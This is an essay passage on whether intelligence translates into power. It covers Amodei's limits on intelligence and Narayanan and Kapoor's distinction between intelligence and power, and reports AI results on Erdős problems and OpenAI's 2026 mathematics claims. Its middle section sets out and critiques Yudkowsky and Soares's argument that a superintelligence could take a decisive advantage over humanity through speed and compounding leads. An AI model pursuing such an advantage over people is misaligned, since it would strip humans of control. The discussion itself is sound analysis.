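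But foresight is only one part of a domain of action, and an agent can sometimes manage without it. People who can't predict a storm next winter can still build a harbour wall this summer. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a forecast by responding to changes in temperature. Averages are also easier to predict than particular days, so a Norwegian farmer knows that January will be colder than July. In an unpredictable world, intelligence may widen an agent's domain most by helping it find plans that work whatever happens.

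### What else a clever mind has to wait for

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discusses chaos as one of several limits on what intelligence can do in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Borrowing from economics, he asks what else intelligence needs to be useful, and when more of it stops helping. An air force, for example, needs both planes and pilots, and extra pilots are little use without more planes.

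The first limit he gives on what intelligence can do is the speed of the outside world. Cells take time to grow, and measuring five-year survival in patients takes five years. Another is missing data. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but lack the experiments to decide between them. Some systems are also too complex to predict. People can refuse to take part in a plan or pass laws against it. Finally, some things are physically impossible, such as sending a message faster than light.

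A hypothetical drug project shows how much the first of these matters. Suppose it takes ten years, of which researchers spend two thinking and eight waiting for the results of four experiments, each lasting two years. A mind that thought 10,000 times faster would cut the thinking to less than two hours, but the project would still take eight years, making it only 1.25 times as fast. If that mind was also better at choosing experiments and needed just one, the project would take about two years, making it five times as fast.

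Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. He thinks a very intelligent system would eventually find ways around many of them, such as by running faster experiments on cells in a dish, though it could never get around the laws of physics. He predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. That speedup of about tenfold would be huge, but far smaller than the increase in thinking speed he imagines. The figure is a guess by someone whose company sells AI, and it depends on how many experiments turn out to be avoidable, which no one can know before doing the biology.

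In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasize that intelligence differs from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have vastly more power than people did thousands of years ago, although their brains are much the same, and Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to technology. They also see AI as a technology that people can use to increase their own power, so they don't expect human abilities to stay fixed while machines improve. They think a society that worries about AI should pay attention to what it allows AI systems to control.

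The distinction between intelligence and power is sound. A prisoner who is brilliant at chemistry can do less in the world than a dull heir with an army. But the two aren't independent, because people needed intelligence to invent every tool that made them more powerful than their ancestors. The argument shows that there can be a long delay between having a good mind and having much control over the world, and that other people can make the delay longer.

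### Can a small advantage be decisive?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think the delay could be short. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website for their 2025 book, argues that a machine might gain a decisive advantage by being much better than humans in only one or two respects, such as speed. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. Even if a machine needed 1,000 switches in a row to do the work of one firing, it could think about 10,000 times faster than a person. This estimates what the hardware would permit, since nobody knows how to write the program.

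They also argue that small advantages grow quickly. If two groups start with equal resources, and one grows by 3 per cent a year and the other by 5, the second will have nearly seven times as much as the first after 100 years. In a war or a race for a patent, a smaller lead may be enough, because the winner often takes everything.

Their historical example is the Spanish conquistadors, who overpowered much larger groups although the brains on both sides were alike. This shows that a lead in technology and planning can be decisive, but the similarity in brains makes it weaker evidence about intelligence. The Spanish had inherited steel, ships and horses from other people. Hernán Cortés also had many thousands of local allies against the Aztecs, and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting. Narayanan and Kapoor could use the same case to argue that power comes from accumulated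 technology and other people's help.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a better mind would develop its own technology and find its own allies. That seems right in many cases, but how fast it could do so depends on the limits Amodei describes and on whether its rivals could use the same tools. Compound growth also has limits, since the group growing at 5 per cent stays ahead only until it runs short of something else, such as land, energy or time on a machine that grows cells.

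Gaining a decisive advantage over others is also different from widening what everyone can do. A chess player who improves wins games that the opponent would otherwise have won. The conquistadors greatly expanded what they could do, partly by taking power from the Aztecs. A vaccine, by contrast, lets people prevent deaths that nobody could prevent before. An agent that wants only to win may not care about the difference, and intelligence can be useful to it either way.

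### Sixty-eight of Erdős's questions

Mathematics is a good test of what thinking can do by itself, because mathematicians don't need a laboratory or have to wait for experiments. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) left hundreds of unsolved problems, and AI systems have begun to solve some of them. Companies usually announce their successes without saying how many attempts failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore chose the problems in advance and reported every result.

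Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested five AI models on unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a website of Erdős problems, picked those he found most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open. His selection became 68 statements, which the models had to prove or disprove in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model got one attempt at each statement, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 and that the other four models solved none.

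The researchers then gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets. It solved three more of the problems, and the whole effort used over $220,000 of computing.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 (solved in the main test) | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (solved in the main test) | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
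| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, from 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of numbers in which every selection has a different total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also have this property, and their largest member is 7 instead of 8. Erdős asked how small the largest member can be. He believed that for *n* such numbers it must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The fraction is 8/16, or 0.5, for the first set and 7/16, or about 0.44, for the second. With larger sets, mathematicians had got it down to about 0.22. Astra proved Erdős wrong by showing that for any fraction above zero, some set falls below it.

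A score of 2 out of 68 probably understates Astra's mathematical ability, because a system may find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean. An OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem, about points in a plane that are exactly one unit apart, with an 18-page proof. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mostly because Lean's library lacked a result that the proof relied on.

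The score also soon became outdated as a measure of which problems AI could solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which tracks the test, counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. The count includes solutions by humans as well as AI, but many came from a single large release by OpenAI. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and claimed at least 372 solutions, or roughly 9 per cent. Only 127 of these came with code that a computer could check. OpenAI hasn't said which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether they have anything in common.

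AI systems do much better on problems that people have already solved. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, used ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. The best system solved nine, and Astra on its own solved seven for $36. AI can evidently do a task that a specialist has recently managed, but it could not solve most of Bloom's problems, at least at $300 each.

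### What can anyone do with the answers?

These systems have produced new results, but it is harder to say how original their ideas are. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof about unit distances used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to the problem, and that mathematicians solved other problems with related techniques within days. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results OpenAI announced in August relied on other people's recent ideas without proper credit. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem can require only a small change to a known method. They also note that the test measures solving problems, not finding them, and that many mathematicians consider finding the right question harder.

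People asked all these questions and decided what would count as an answer, so the systems' success can't show that intelligence would be useful in a project with no human connection. But it isn't evidence against this either. Whether a set of numbers has distinct totals doesn't depend on human taste, and an agent that needed such a set for its own purposes could use Astra's proof as well as anyone.

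Success in mathematics is also a poor guide to success elsewhere, because mathematics avoids most of Amodei's limits. No experiment has to run for years, and nobody has to agree to take part. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, in the psychologist Gary Marcus's newsletter, compares OpenAI's choice of subject to a drunk looking for his keys under a streetlight. On this view, the most impressive results come from mathematics and programming because those subjects suit the models. That is a reasonable objection to expecting equally rapid progress in medicine, but it leaves open whether the same abilities would help there once the data came in.

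A solution may also add nothing to what people can do. In October 2026, OpenAI claimed that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of elementary particles, is mathematically sound. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI was keeping the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Even if the proof is correct, many physicists will work as before, because the theory's predictions already agree with their measurements. They would better understand why the theory works but would gain no new tools.

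In the same announcement, OpenAI said that its model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how quickly any method can solve certain problems. This claim could matter more, because if other researchers confirm it, one supposed limit on thinking never existed. But disproving the limit doesn't provide a fast program for solving those problems.

The October release also contained a result closer to practical use, a faster way to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers behind much of modern computing. With the method students learn, doubling the width and height of two grids makes multiplying them take 8 times as long. With the new method, it should eventually take only about 4.8 times as long (2^2.25). For big enough grids, that would let people finish calculations that are now impractical. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, adds that nobody has yet found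 a case where the new method is faster in practice.
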